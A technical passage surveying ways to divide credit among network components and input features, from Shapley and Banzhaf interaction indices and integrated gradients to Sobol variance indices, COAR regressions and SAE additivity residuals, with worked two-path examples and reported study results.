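An interaction index gives scores to groups as well as to single parts, usually up to a maximum order such as pairs. Most indices average the quantity

Δ_S v(T) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|L|) v(T ∪ L), summed over all subsets L of S,

which is the interaction term of the group S measured while the parts in T are intact. With T empty it is m(S). All four axioms have natural versions for groups, but together they no longer single out one rule. Each index adds an axiom or drops one. Below, C(p, q) is the number of ways to choose q things from p.

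- The Shapley interaction index, which Grabisch and Roubens proposed in its general form in 1999, is Σ [|T|! (n − |T| − |S|)! / (n − |S| + 1)!] · Δ_S v(T) over all T outside S. It adds a recursive axiom, by which the score of a pair is the Shapley value of one part with the other always present, minus its value with the other absent. It drops efficiency. It has no maximum order, and a term m(R) gives every subgroup S the amount m(R)/(|R| − |S| + 1).
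- The Banzhaf interaction index is the plain average of Δ_S v(T) over all T outside S. It satisfies the same recursive axiom but starts from Banzhaf values. A term m(R) gives every subgroup m(R)/2^(|R|−|S|).
- The n-Shapley values of Bordt and von Luxburg restore efficiency. Groups of the maximum order keep their Shapley interaction index, and smaller groups absorb a correction. When the order rises from n − 1 to n, the score of a smaller group S changes by B times the sum of the Shapley interaction indices of all groups of size n that contain S, where B is the Bernoulli number with index n − |S|. For pairs, this means subtracting from each part's Shapley value half of all pair scores that involve it.
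- The Shapley–Taylor index of order k gives groups smaller than k their own term m(S), and gives groups of size k the amount (k/n) Σ Δ_S v(T)/C(n − 1, |T|). It keeps efficiency and adds an interaction distribution axiom, by which a pure interaction among many parts contributes nothing to groups smaller than k. Larger terms are thus shared equally among their subgroups of size k.
- Faith-Shap of order ℓ extends the idea of the best approximation from sums to polynomials with terms of up to ℓ parts. It keeps all four axioms and adds only the requirement of being such a best fit. Its score is m(S) + (−1)^(ℓ−|S|) · |S|/(ℓ + |S|) · C(ℓ, |S|) · Σ m(R) C(|R| − 1, ℓ)/C(|R| + ℓ − 1, ℓ + |S|), over all R larger than ℓ that contain S.
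- Faith-Banzhaf is the best fit when all groups count equally. It replaces efficiency with the merging property, and its score is m(S) + (−1)^(ℓ−|S|) Σ m(R) C(|R| − |S| − 1, ℓ − |S|)/2^(|R|−|S|), over the same R.

Bordt and von Luxburg proved that n-Shapley values, Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap agree whenever the model has no interactions above the maximum order. For the two paths, all three return 1, 2 and 3 at order two, the original interaction terms. They differ only in where they put the interactions that they have no room for. Suppose that three parts have a single joint term c and the researcher reports only single parts and pairs:

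| Index | Each part | Each pair | Sum of all scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | c/3 | c/2 | 5c/2 |
| Banzhaf interaction | c/4 | c/2 | 9c/4 |
| n-Shapley, order 2 | −c/6 | c/2 | c |
| Shapley–Taylor, order 2 | 0 | c/3 | c |
| Faith-Shap, order 2 | −c/6 | c/2 | c |
| Faith-Banzhaf, order 2 | −c/4 | c/2 | 3c/4 |

n-Shapley values and Faith-Shap stop agreeing when there are four parts. n-Shapley then gives each pair a third of the joint term, while Faith-Shap gives each pair three tenths.

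Dhamdhere and colleagues object to n-Shapley's negative scores, which can occur even when no part ever lowers the output. If each of three parts also adds 1 by itself, the n-Shapley score of a part is 1 − c/6, which is negative when c exceeds 6. (They print 1 − c/3, but with that figure the scores do not sum to the total.) Tsai and colleagues object in turn that the Shapley–Taylor score of a single part depends only on what it adds to the empty set, which in patching terms makes it a denoising score. Their example is a team of 11 people in which one person alone achieves nothing, each member of a larger team contributes 1, and every pair loses 0.2 through friction. The full team then achieves 11 − 55 × 0.2 = 0. Every Shapley–Taylor score is zero, although teams of 2 to 10 people all produce something. Faith-Shap gives 0.95 to each person and −0.191 to each pair, close to the 1 and −0.2 used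 to build the example.

Averaging over contexts can also cancel out opposite interactions. Let the score be 1 when at least two of three parts are intact, and 0 otherwise. Any two parts complement each other when the third is missing, with Δ = 1, and duplicate each other when it is present, with Δ = −1. The Shapley interaction index of every pair is the average, 0. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, argue that one signed number cannot represent both kinds of dependence. They report the largest positive value over all contexts as synergy and the magnitude of the most negative value as redundancy. Both would be 1 here. Because these are extremes, a single unusual context can determine them.

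The sign of a pair score can also mislead readers. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does This Interaction Affect Me?*, discuss the review "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie". Shapley–Taylor gives "bad" and "awful" a positive joint score because either word is enough to make the prediction negative and their effects overlap. A reader who takes this score as the phrase's contribution would wrongly conclude that the two words make the prediction more positive. Tsang and colleagues use non-additivity only to detect which words belong together, then score the group by v(S) − v(∅), its whole effect in isolation. This score measures something different from the pair score, and both are easy to report.

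### Shapley values as averaged gradients

Attribution patching estimates the effect of A from a slope, which is 1 on the corrupted prompt and 4 on the clean one. The Shapley value of 2.5 is the average slope on the way between them, and this holds in general. Let x_i be the probability that part i is intact, independently of the others. The expected score is

g(x) = Σ m(R) · (product of x_i over all i in R),

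which game theorists call the multilinear extension of v. Its slope in x_i, at a point where all probabilities equal t, is Σ m(R) t^(|R|−1) over the groups that contain i. Integrating from t = 0 to t = 1 turns each power of t into 1/|R| and gives the Shapley value, a result that Dhamdhere and colleagues credit to Guillermo Owen's work of 1972. For path A the slope is 1 + 3t, and its integral is 2.5.

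The indices for groups come from the same diagonal. For a pair, each index is a weighted average over t of the mixed second derivative of g, which is ct for a three-way term of size c. The Shapley interaction index weights all values of t equally and gets c/2. The Banzhaf index uses only t = 1/2 and also gets c/2. Shapley–Taylor at order two uses the weight 2(1 − t) and gets c/3, because it gives more weight to contexts in which most other parts are ablated. Faith-Shap uses the weight 6t(1 − t), which is largest at t = 1/2.

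Integrated gradients, a standard method for attributing a prediction to its inputs, has a similar formula. Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025), in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, write it as

a_i = (x_i − x̃_i) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x̃ + t(x − x̃)) dt,

where x̃ is a baseline input. The scores sum to f(x) − f(x̃). But f is the model itself, run on inputs partway between x̃ and x, whereas g averages over runs in which every part is either fully intact or fully ablated. The two agree if f is linear in each input separately. Otherwise they can differ, as with f = a²b and a baseline of zero. At the corners, where a and b are 0 or 1, this function equals ab, so the Shapley values are 1/2 and 1/2. Integrated gradients gives 2/3 to a and 1/3 to b because it also registers the curvature in a.

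Butler, Feng and Djurić obtain pair scores by applying the operation twice, which divides the interaction in yet another way. The pair score is half of the 3-point interaction term, or 1.5 points, and each path alone gets 0.75.

The circuit method EAP-IG-inputs scores the connections between components in a related way. It moves the input embeddings in steps from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, averages the gradient at each connection, and multiplies that average by the total change in the upstream activation. Moving the embeddings in a straight line does not move the network's internal activations in a straight line, so the scores need not sum to the total effect. Connections at different depths also carry the same signal in sequence, so summing over all of them counts it more than once. Like the Shapley value, the method averages between two end points, but it satisfies neither efficiency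 nor the formula above.

The averaging still seems to help. *Circuit Fingerprints* (Saurez, Sengar and Har, 2026) compared EAP-IG-inputs with a version that uses the gradient at one point, on 11 combinations of model and task. The circuits found with EAP-IG-inputs were closer to the full model's behaviour in eight cases and tied in three. On multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.2-1B, the distance from the full model's behaviour was 0.05 with EAP-IG-inputs and 0.13 with the single gradient.

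### Dividing credit inside a network

*Circuit Fingerprints* also contains a direct use of the Shapley value. Where UNPACK gives a head's query, key and value a third of the credit each by convention, Saurez and colleagues treat the three as players in a game. They run the head with each of the eight mixtures of clean and corrupted queries, keys and values. The score S of a mixture is how far the head's output points in the direction that separates the two answer tokens. The share of the query is then

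φ_Q = ⅓(S_Q − S_∅) + ⅙(S_QK − S_K) + ⅙(S_QV − S_V) + ⅓(S_QKV − S_KV),

where the subscripts list the clean inputs. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the query has the largest share in name movers, and the key has the largest share in S-inhibition heads. The result for name movers fits what Wang and colleagues found by path patching, that S-inhibition heads act on their queries.

Eight runs per head are enough to calculate the Shapley values exactly. But the calculation covers only the last token position, and the total it divides is a direction in the head's output, not the logit difference. Saurez and colleagues use the shares as weights for tracing credit further back. On IOI in GPT-2 small, their circuits were about twice as far from the full model as those from the gradient methods (0.06 against 0.03). The comparison is between complete methods, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the Shapley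 weights.

The axioms apply to any set function, and statisticians use the same formula to divide a variance, so a Shapley score is hard to interpret without knowing what it divides. *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) scores heads by φ_i = m(i) + ½ Σ m(ij), which is the Shapley value without interactions among three or more heads. Here v is the joint entropy of the positions the heads attend to most, which measures how varied the attention patterns are and does not involve the model's output.

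Removing the lowest-scoring 20 percent of heads from GPT-2 raised its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 28.4 to 33.4 on a set of mathematics problems. Removing heads at random raised it to about 38, but random removal was sometimes better when less than about 12 percent of heads were removed. There are two reasons to doubt that these scores are shares of a total. First, the omitted terms are not small. A three-head term in the first layer has a size of about 5.4, and the pair terms range from 5.4 to 6.2. Second, by inclusion–exclusion, the pair term of an entropy is minus the mutual information of the two heads, but Bouchaffra adds the mutual information with a plus sign, so a head scores higher for duplicating others.

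### The cost of the average

An exact Shapley value requires v for all 2ⁿ groups, so researchers usually estimate it by sampling. They restore the parts one at a time in a random order, record the gain from each, and repeat with new orders. One order of the 144 heads of GPT-2 small takes 145 runs and yields one gain per head. The gains in any order sum to the total, so efficiency holds exactly even after one order. The error in each head's share shrinks with the square root of the number of orders.

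Interactions are harder to estimate. Tsai and colleagues explained a sentiment classifier on 15-word film reviews, each with 32,768 subsets of words. To bring the mean squared error of the pair scores below 0.001, Faith-Shap needed about 890 runs because it can use regression. Shapley–Taylor and the Shapley interaction index, both estimated from random orders, needed about 2,800 and 4,000 runs respectively. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2023), in *SHAP-IQ*, developed a sampling method that covers all these indices and found that converting the estimates to n-Shapley values amplifies their noise. Bordt and von Luxburg tested functions with one known interaction. They could estimate a three-way interaction precisely, but even with a million samples they could only detect a seven-way one. With too few samples, a high-order interaction produced spurious lower-order effects.

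Hundreds of parts require an assumption about v. SPEX, a method from 2025, assumes that only a few interactions matter and that each involves few parts. It works with the Fourier coefficients

F(T) = 2⁻ⁿ Σ (−1)^(|S∩T|) v(S), summed over all groups S,

and chooses its ablations so that a decoding algorithm can recover the large coefficients without trying every group. With 100 parts and interactions of up to five, it needs about 20,000 runs, although there are about 79 million candidate groups. The other scores follow from the coefficients. The Shapley value, for example, is −2 Σ F(T)/|T| over the groups of odd size that contain the part. For path A, F is (0 − 1 + 2 − 6)/4 = −1.25, which again gives 2.5. Researchers can therefore run the ablations first and choose an index later.

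In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of runs by another factor of about ten. They observed that when a group interacts strongly, its subgroups tend to as well. For the strongest interactions in a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, on average more than 80 percent of the subgroups with one fewer member were also among the strongest. Decision trees learn such nested patterns easily, so ProxySPEX ablates random groups, fits boosted trees to the results, and computes Fourier coefficients from the trees. About 200 coefficients were enough.

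*Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which single-word Shapley scores missed an interaction between words. The researchers gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem with an obvious right answer, and it answered correctly only 8 percent of the time. The single-word scores attributed the errors to the word "trolley", but replacing it with "tram" changed little. SPEX found a joint effect of two occurrences of "trolley" with "pulling" and "lever". After the researchers replaced all four words, the model almost always answered correctly.

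Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They took v to be the model's accuracy on history questions from an exam benchmark, with the removed heads set to zero, and studied layers 1–3, 14–16 and 30–32 separately. They then used the model fitted by ProxySPEX to choose which heads to keep. On new questions, the pruned models were more accurate than those chosen by an additive regression or by taking the best of 5,000 random selections, and in some cases more accurate than the intact model. The early layers were nearly additive, while interactions made up much more of the variation in the later layers. Most of these interactions were between heads of the same layer.

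The comparison with the additive regression is good evidence that interactions among heads matter for pruning, but weaker evidence that any one head's Shapley value is accurate. Each group of three layers has 96 heads, and nearly all random selections keep between a third and two thirds of them. The Shapley value gives equal weight to every selection size, including selections that leave out only one or two heads, which almost never appear in the trees' training data. Butler and colleagues also report that the trees do poorly when a group of inputs interacts but its subgroups have no effect, as in three-way parity.

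### Credit and causal order

Equal splitting ignores the direction in which a network computes. Suppose that head A finds the right name and head B, in a later layer, reads A's output and writes the name to the logits. The score is 1 if both are intact and 0 if either is ablated. Each head gets 1/2, as if they worked side by side. One might object that the shares should reflect the fact that A makes B's contribution possible, or that B only passes on what A found.

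Frye, Rowat and Feige proposed asymmetric Shapley values in 2020. They drop the symmetry axiom and average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. Heskes, Sijben and colleagues, in the same year, kept all the axioms and changed v. In their causal Shapley values, setting some parts to their original values lets everything downstream respond. For the two heads, this means copying A's clean activation into a corrupted run and letting B recompute, so that A alone already brings the answer back. The two changes can be combined:

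| Parts outside the group | v(A) | v(B) | v(AB) | Equal split (A, B) | A always first (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stay ablated | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½, ½ | 0, 1 |
| respond to the change | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½, ½ | 1, 0 |

Respecting causal order gives all the credit to B in one case and all of it to A in the other. Causal order therefore doesn't determine how to divide the credit unless we also decide what the remaining parts do. In the two-path example, placing A before B gives scores of 1 and 5, the same as the graph with frozen attention.

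Shapley Flow, which Jiaxuan Wang, Jenna Wiens and Scott Lundberg introduced in 2021, avoids the choice between A and B by giving credit to connections. The credit that enters a component equals the credit that leaves it. In the chain, the connections from A to B and from B to the output each carry 1. The scores add up to the total across any cut through the graph, not across all components, so they describe a route and do not rank the heads along it.

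All three proposals address a model's input features, where the causal graph is usually an assumption. In a transformer, the graph is known. But heads in the same layer don't receive each other's output, so they have no causal order, and most of the interactions that Butler and colleagues found in late layers are between such heads. A rule that respects causal order still has to divide their joint effect in some other way. Asymmetric Shapley values average over both orders, as ordinary Shapley values do.

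## Third position: divide the variance of the output

The Shapley value divides one number, the total effect of restoring every part. But a behaviour is a pattern over many inputs, and a researcher may want to know why the output differs from one input to another. On this view, a part's importance is the share of the output's variance caused by variation in that part. If a head adds the same 2 points to the logit difference on every prompt, it supplies much of the average score but explains none of the differences between prompts. Chen and colleagues ran into this problem when first-layer components received high credit on every prompt.

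In global sensitivity analysis, engineers and statisticians have long used variance shares to find out which uncertain inputs matter most in a simulation. If the inputs vary independently, the shares are never negative and sum to one, and each interaction gets its own share, so it doesn't have to be split among the inputs. The method also doesn't require a choice between a clean and a corrupted starting point, because it averages over all the states the other parts can take.

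A researcher applying the method to a network has to decide what varies. One option is to give each part its activation from a randomly chosen prompt. Another is to keep or zero each part at random on a fixed prompt. The head that always adds 2 points has no share of the variance under the first option but can have a large share under the second. Guo and colleagues' study of transformer components used both swapped and zeroed activations.

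### Splitting a function into uncorrelated terms

Let f be the output and X₁, …, X_d the inputs, which here are the states of the parts under study. Assume that the inputs are random and independent. For a group w, let E[f | X_w] be the average of f when the inputs in w keep their values and all others vary. In 1948 Wassily Hoeffding found a way to split f into one term per group. Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues (2023), in *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs*, write the terms as

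f_u = Σ (−1)^(|u|−|w|) E[f | X_w], summed over all subsets w of u.

This is the inclusion–exclusion rule that produced the interaction terms m, applied to averages instead of single runs. The first term, f_∅, is the overall mean. For one input, f_i = E[f | X_i] − f_∅, and for two, f_ij = E[f | X_i, X_j] − f_i − f_j − f_∅. The terms of all groups add up to f. Statisticians also call this decomposition the functional ANOVA, after the analysis of variance.

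The terms are useful because they are uncorrelated, which can be proved in two steps. First, averaging f_u over any one of its own inputs, X_i, gives zero. Because the inputs are independent, averaging E[f | X_w] over X_i removes i from w, so the term for each subset that contains i cancels the term for the same subset without i, which has the opposite sign. Second, for any two different groups u and w, at least one input belongs to only one of them. Averaging the product f_u f_w over that input first leaves one factor constant and makes the other zero, so the whole product averages to zero.

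This property, called orthogonality, removes all cross terms from the variance. With V_u for the variance of f_u, the total is

V = Σ V_u, summed over all groups except the empty one.

The Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol turned these variances into indices in the early 1990s. Several versions are in use:

- The index of a group is S_u = V_u/V. For a single input, this is the first-order index, S_i. For a larger group, it is the share due to the interaction of exactly those inputs.
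- The closed index of a group is the sum of S_w over all subsets w of u. It equals Var(E[f | X_u])/V, the share that the group explains by itself.
- The total index of an input, S_Ti, is the sum of S_u over all groups that contain i. It equals the average variance that remains when every input except X_i is fixed, divided by V.

The total index came last, introduced by Homma and Saltelli in 1996, according to *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs* (2018). An input with a large first-order index is important, and one with a small total index is unimportant. An input's total index minus its first-order index measures its involvement in interactions.

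### The two paths again

Suppose that each path of the example v = a + 2b + 3ab stays intact with probability one half, independently of the other. The four scores 0, 1, 2 and 6 are then equally likely. Their mean is 2.25 and their variance is 5.1875. Hoeffding's terms are:

| Group | Term | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 (a − ½) | 1.5625 | 0.301 |
| B | 3.5 (b − ½) | 3.0625 | 0.590 |
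| A and B | 3 (a − ½)(b − ½) | 0.5625 | 0.108 |

The total indices are 0.410 for A and 0.699 for B. They sum to 1.108 because both include the interaction.

The coefficients 2.5 and 3.5 are the average gains from adding each path, which for two paths are also the Shapley values. With more paths and the same probability, the average gains would be Banzhaf values. The variances are the squares of the Fourier coefficients in the previous section; for A, the variance is (−1.25)² = 1.5625. A researcher who has run SPEX can therefore compute Sobol indices without running the model again.

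The interaction supplies 3 of the 6 points when both paths are intact, but only 11 percent of the variance. The coefficients for path A (2.5) and path B each include half of the interaction, and only what remains after this averaging counts as interaction variance. The interaction share can therefore be small even when noising and denoising give very different scores, as they do here for A (4 and 1).

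The shares also depend on how often the researcher ablates each path. If each path stays intact with probability p, the coefficients for A and B become 1 + 3p and 2 + 3p. As p rises from near 0 to near 1, they move from the denoising scores to the noising scores. At p = 0.9, the shares are 0.374 for A, 0.604 for B and 0.022 for the interaction.

Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021) saw the practical effect of this choice in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, where they scored the words of film reviews for a sentiment classifier. They tested each ranking by deleting the highest-scoring words and measuring how well the classifier still performed, so a lower figure is better. Total indices computed from reviews with about half the words missing reached 0.662, worse than the 0.531 from removing one word at a time. When Fel and colleagues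 removed far fewer words per sample, the figure for total indices improved to 0.527. Reviews missing half their words often lacked the ones that carried the sentiment, so they revealed little about the role of the others.

### Estimating the indices

Averaging over every combination of states is impossible for more than a few dozen parts, but random samples can replace it. The estimator named after Jansen, which Fel and colleagues used, starts from N pairs of independent random settings, x_j and y_j. For each input i, it also needs a hybrid x_j⁽ⁱ⁾, which is x_j with its i-th entry taken from y_j. Then

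S_Ti ≈ Σ [f(x_j) − f(x_j⁽ⁱ⁾)]² / (2NV), and S_i ≈ 1 − Σ [f(y_j) − f(x_j⁽ⁱ⁾)]² / (2NV).

The variance of a quantity is half the average squared difference between two independent draws of it. The settings x_j and x_j⁽ⁱ⁾ differ only in input i, so the first sum measures the variance that input i causes when all other inputs are fixed. The settings y_j and x_j⁽ⁱ⁾ share only input i, so the second sum measures the variance that remains when input i is fixed.

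Switching path A changes the score by 1 if B is ablated and by 4 if B is intact. The two draws differ in A's state half the time, so half the average squared difference is ½ × ½ × (1 + 16)/2 = 2.125, or 0.410 of the variance. The total index is thus an average of squared patching scores across contexts.

The method takes N runs for the x_j, N for the y_j and N for each of the d sets of hybrids, or N(d + 2) in all. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, it takes 4,672 runs when N = 32 and 146,000 when N = 1,000. These runs give first-order and total indices, but computing separate indices for pairs requires more runs.

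Researchers disagree on whether this is computationally feasible for neural networks. Miao and Matveev (2025), in *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, analysed a small network that predicts diabetes from eight measurements. They used up to 65,536 sample points and concluded that the method is practically impossible for larger convolutional networks. The indices were still useful for the small network. A network retrained on only glucose, body mass index, age and insulin was right about 80 percent of the time, compared with 82.5 percent for the original and 69 percent for one trained on the other four measurements.

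Fel and colleagues, however, had already applied Sobol indices to large image classifiers. They divided each image into 121 regions and used 3,936 runs per image. In a test with 49 regions, the ranking after 1,000 runs correlated at 0.8 with the ranking after 10,000. The two findings are compatible, because ranking a hundred regions takes far fewer runs than estimating each index precisely, and grouping the pixels keeps d small. In a transformer, the number of runs needed likewise depends on whether the parts are layers, heads or neurons.

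### The Shapley value of the variance

First-order indices leave the interactions out, and total indices count them more than once. To get shares that sum to one, we can apply the Shapley value to the variance itself. Let the worth of a group be the variance that it explains by itself, Var(E[f | X_u]). By orthogonality, this is the sum of V_w over all subsets w of u, so the interaction terms of this game are simply the variances V_u. The Shapley value splits each of them equally:

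φ_i = Σ V_u/|u|, summed over all groups u that contain i.

Art Owen proved this in 2014. Because no variance is negative, φ_i is at least V_i, which leaves out the interactions, and at most V·S_Ti, which counts them in full. In the example, A gets 0.301 + 0.108/2 = 0.355 and B gets 0.645, each between its first-order and total indices. N(d + 2) runs are enough to estimate both bounds, and if the bounds are close, there is no need to estimate the Shapley value separately.

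Song, Nelson and Staum (2016), in *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis*, named these values Shapley effects. They also showed that the values stay the same if a group's worth is instead defined as the average variance that remains when everything outside the group is fixed. Rabitti and Borgonovo, in *A Shapley–Owen Index for Interaction Quantification*, extended the approach to score interactions.

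Shapley effects divide the variance of the output rather than the score, so they differ from the Shapley values of the score by more than a change of unit. As fractions of the 6 points, those Shapley values are 0.417 for A and 0.583 for B. Variance depends on squared effects, and squaring moves credit towards the part with the larger effect.

This shift can be large when many parts each contribute a little. If ten heads each add 1 point to a score and another head adds 10, with no interactions, the single head contributes half of the 20 points. But if each head independently stays intact with probability one half, the single head accounts for 100/110 of the variance, or 91 percent. Ranking by variance therefore favours concentrated mechanisms over distributed ones.

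Squaring also removes the sign. A negative name mover that lowers the logit difference by 2 has the same index as a head that raises it by 2. For the same reason, a score that requires both of two parts has the same variance shares as a score that requires at least one of them.

Fel and colleagues tried to restore the sign by removing each region once from the intact image and attaching the sign of the change to the region's total index. This improved the deletion figure from 0.662 to 0.598 on film reviews, but on images with a single object it made the figures worse for all four networks. One removal gives the sign in only one context. In the earlier example a − 2ab, where the sign of A's effect depends on B, the first-order index of A at p = ½ is zero, and all of A's influence is in the interaction.

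### When the inputs depend on each other

The proof of orthogonality used independence twice. In a network running normally, the activations of different components are not independent, because they all respond to the same prompt and later components take the output of earlier ones as input.

Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, give a simple example of what then goes wrong. Let f = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are normally distributed with variance 1 and correlation ρ. There is no interaction in f, but the usual formulas give

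f₁ = (β₁ + β₂ρ)x₁, f₂ = (β₂ + β₁ρ)x₂ and f₁₂ = −β₂ρx₁ − β₁ρx₂.

With β₁ = β₂ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the variance of f is 3, but the variances of the three terms sum to 5.25. Each first-order index is 0.75, because knowing one input gives information about the other. Each total index is 0.25, because fixing one input reduces the variance of the other. The first-order indices sum to 1.5 and the total indices to 0.5, so the total index no longer includes the first-order one. *On quantile oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) notes that both kinds of failure can occur with dependent inputs.

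One response is to require only that each term be uncorrelated with the terms of its own subgroups. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) traces this approach from Stone (1994) to Hooker (2007). *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur, 2011) bases importance scores on such a decomposition.

Owen and Prieur raise two objections. First, the method needs a joint distribution without holes. It fails if two inputs can each be 0 or 1 but are never both 1, as would happen with two heads that are never active on the same prompt. It fails even for correlated normal variables. Second, an importance score can be negative, so an input that f ignores, which scores zero, can rank above one that f uses.

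Il Idrissi and colleagues proved that a unique decomposition exists under two weaker conditions. No group of inputs may determine another group exactly, unless one contains the other, and the remaining dependence must stay below a limit that they define using correlations between functions of different groups. The first condition is mild for measurements of the physical world, but natural activations in a transformer can break it, because the embeddings and the outputs of all first-layer components together determine every later activation.

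Shapley effects are always defined, because they need only the variance that each group of inputs explains. They are also never negative and sum to the total variance. But they can give credit to an input only because it is correlated with another. If f = x₁ and x₂ has a correlation of ρ with x₁, then x₂ gets a share of ρ²/2 without having any effect on f. Owen and Prieur consider this reasonable when the question is how much an input reveals about the output, but for a researcher looking for the components that cause a behaviour, it is a false positive. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) adds that Shapley effects cannot distinguish an interaction in the function from a dependence between its inputs. *Shapley effects and proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2023) compares them with a rule that splits credit proportionally instead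 of equally.

*On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (Saha, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) uses a causal model to rewrite every input as a function of independent noise terms, one for each input, and divides the output's uncertainty among those terms. The paper compares the inputs to runners in a relay race. If the second runner hands over the baton late, the method attributes to that runner only the delay that the first runner didn't cause. The method requires a known causal graph of the inputs with no hidden common causes. Inside a network the graph is known, but a head adds no noise of its own, so the method would attribute all the variation to the prompt and none to the head.

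Researchers who work inside networks can create independence by deciding at random, separately for each part, whether to keep it. Hoeffding's decomposition then holds exactly for the resulting scores. The drawback, as with patching, is a mixture of activations that no prompt would produce.

### Additive fits to random ablations

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) made early large-scale use of random ablations in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*. They developed their method, COAR (component attribution via regression), mainly for image classifiers. For each image, they set a random 5 or 10 percent of the components to zero, record the correct class's margin over the other classes, and repeat this many thousands of times. A linear regression then assigns each component a coefficient, and the sum of the intact components' coefficients, plus a constant, predicts the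 margin.

If each part stays intact independently with probability p, a part's coefficient in the best additive fit is the average gain from adding that part. Its first-order Sobol index is that coefficient squared, multiplied by p(1 − p)/V. COAR therefore measures nearly the same thing as a first-order index but keeps the sign.

Shah and colleagues tested the coefficients on new random ablations and measured the correlation between predicted and actual margins. They compared them with scores from ablating one component at a time, which are noising scores:

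| Network | Components | Ablated at once | COAR | One at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2,306 filters | 10% | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| ResNet-50 | 22,720 filters | 5% | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| ViT-B/16 | 82,944 weight rows | 5% | 0.76 | 0.65 |

Noising scores measure effects with the rest of the network intact, so they poorly predict what happens when a thousand other filters are missing. COAR's coefficients average over such contexts, but they also lose accuracy as the context changes. In the vision transformer ViT-B/16, the correlation fell from 0.76 to 0.58 when the researchers ablated 10 percent of the components instead of 5.

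A correlation of 0.65 means that the additive prediction captures about 42 percent of the variance. The rest is partly interaction and partly estimation error, and the correlations alone don't show how much is due to each. The estimation error arises because the regression for ResNet-50 had to fit 22,720 coefficients to 100,000 ablations.

The coefficients were still good enough to guide edits. Zeroing eight filters of ResNet-50 lowered its accuracy on chain-link fences from 66 to 20 percent and left its overall accuracy almost unchanged. Shah and colleagues also report that COAR makes useful predictions for the language models GPT-2 and Phi-2.

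*Higher Order Component Attribution via Learned Surrogates in High Energy Physics* (Laatu, Bal and colleagues, 2026) replaces the linear regression with a small neural network, so that the fit can include interactions. It studies transformers that classify sprays of particles from collisions, and it scores slightly perturbed input particles rather than internal components. The mixed second and third derivatives of the fitted network serve as scores for pairs and triplets. The fit captured about 99 percent of the variance in the response for a transformer with a physics-based attention mechanism, but typically only 85 to 88 percent for a standard transformer of the same depth, eight blocks. These derivatives describe small changes around the intact input, whereas Sobol indices average over a chosen range of states.

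### The variance above a given order

COAR did not measure how much of the unexplained variance comes from interactions. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) measures this directly. It treats the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) as the parts. An SAE is a network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features, each a fixed direction multiplied by a strength. The features add up to the activation, apart from a reconstruction error, but later layers need not combine their effects by addition.

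For one prompt, Ma and colleagues take the 16 most active features at one layer and token position. They keep a random subset S, subtract the others from the activation, and leave everything else there unchanged, including the reconstruction error. The model then computes a score g(S), such as a logit difference. The SAE Additivity Residual of order r is

SAR_r = min E[(g(S) − h(S))²] / Var(g(S)),

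where the minimum is over all functions h that are sums of terms with at most r features each. SAR₁ is thus the share of variance that no additive account can explain, and SAR₂ is what remains after adding the best pair terms.

Their main theorem connects this residual to the interactions. If each feature stays with probability p, independently of the others, then

SAR_r = Σ [p(1 − p)]^|B| · (E[Δ_B g])² / Var(g), summed over all groups B with more than r features,

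where Δ_B g is the interaction of the group B in one context, as in the previous section, and E averages it over contexts. In other words, SAR_r is the sum of the Sobol indices of all groups larger than r. For the two paths with p = ½, SAR₁ is (1/16) × 3²/5.1875 = 0.108, the interaction share from before. The result depends on independent sampling. A regression that returns Shapley values weights the subsets differently, which makes the memberships dependent, so its residual is not a sum of variance shares.

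A second theorem bounds the ranking errors of the best approximation of order r. Over random pairs of subsets, the pairs it puts in the wrong order account for at most a share SAR_r of the squared differences in score. This share can be much smaller than SAR_r. For example, the best additive fit to the two paths predicts −0.75, 1.75, 2.75 and 5.25 for the true scores 0, 1, 2 and 6. Every prediction is off by 0.75, but all four are in the right order, so the share is zero.

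Ma and colleagues studied three models (Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B) on six behaviours, including IOI, subject–verb agreement and factual recall. For each prompt they ran 384 random subsets, fitted the approximations to 256 and tested them on the other 128. Across the 18 combinations of model and behaviour, the median SAR₁ ranged from 0.015 to 0.082. Individual features therefore explained more than 90 percent of the variance on a typical prompt. These values include some fitting error and varied by about 14 percent when the researchers drew new subsets.

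To test whether this near-additivity belongs to the network or to the features, they randomly rotated the 16 contributions within the space they span. The rotations preserve the sum of the contributions and the average squared size of the change caused by a random removal. The original features had a lower median SAR₁ than the rotated ones in all 18 settings. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the median was 0.022 for the original features and 0.120 for the rotated ones. The difference was negligible in some settings, such as a number-comparison task in the same model, where the medians were 0.065 and 0.066. How strongly the parts of a network interact therefore depends on how a researcher divides it into parts.

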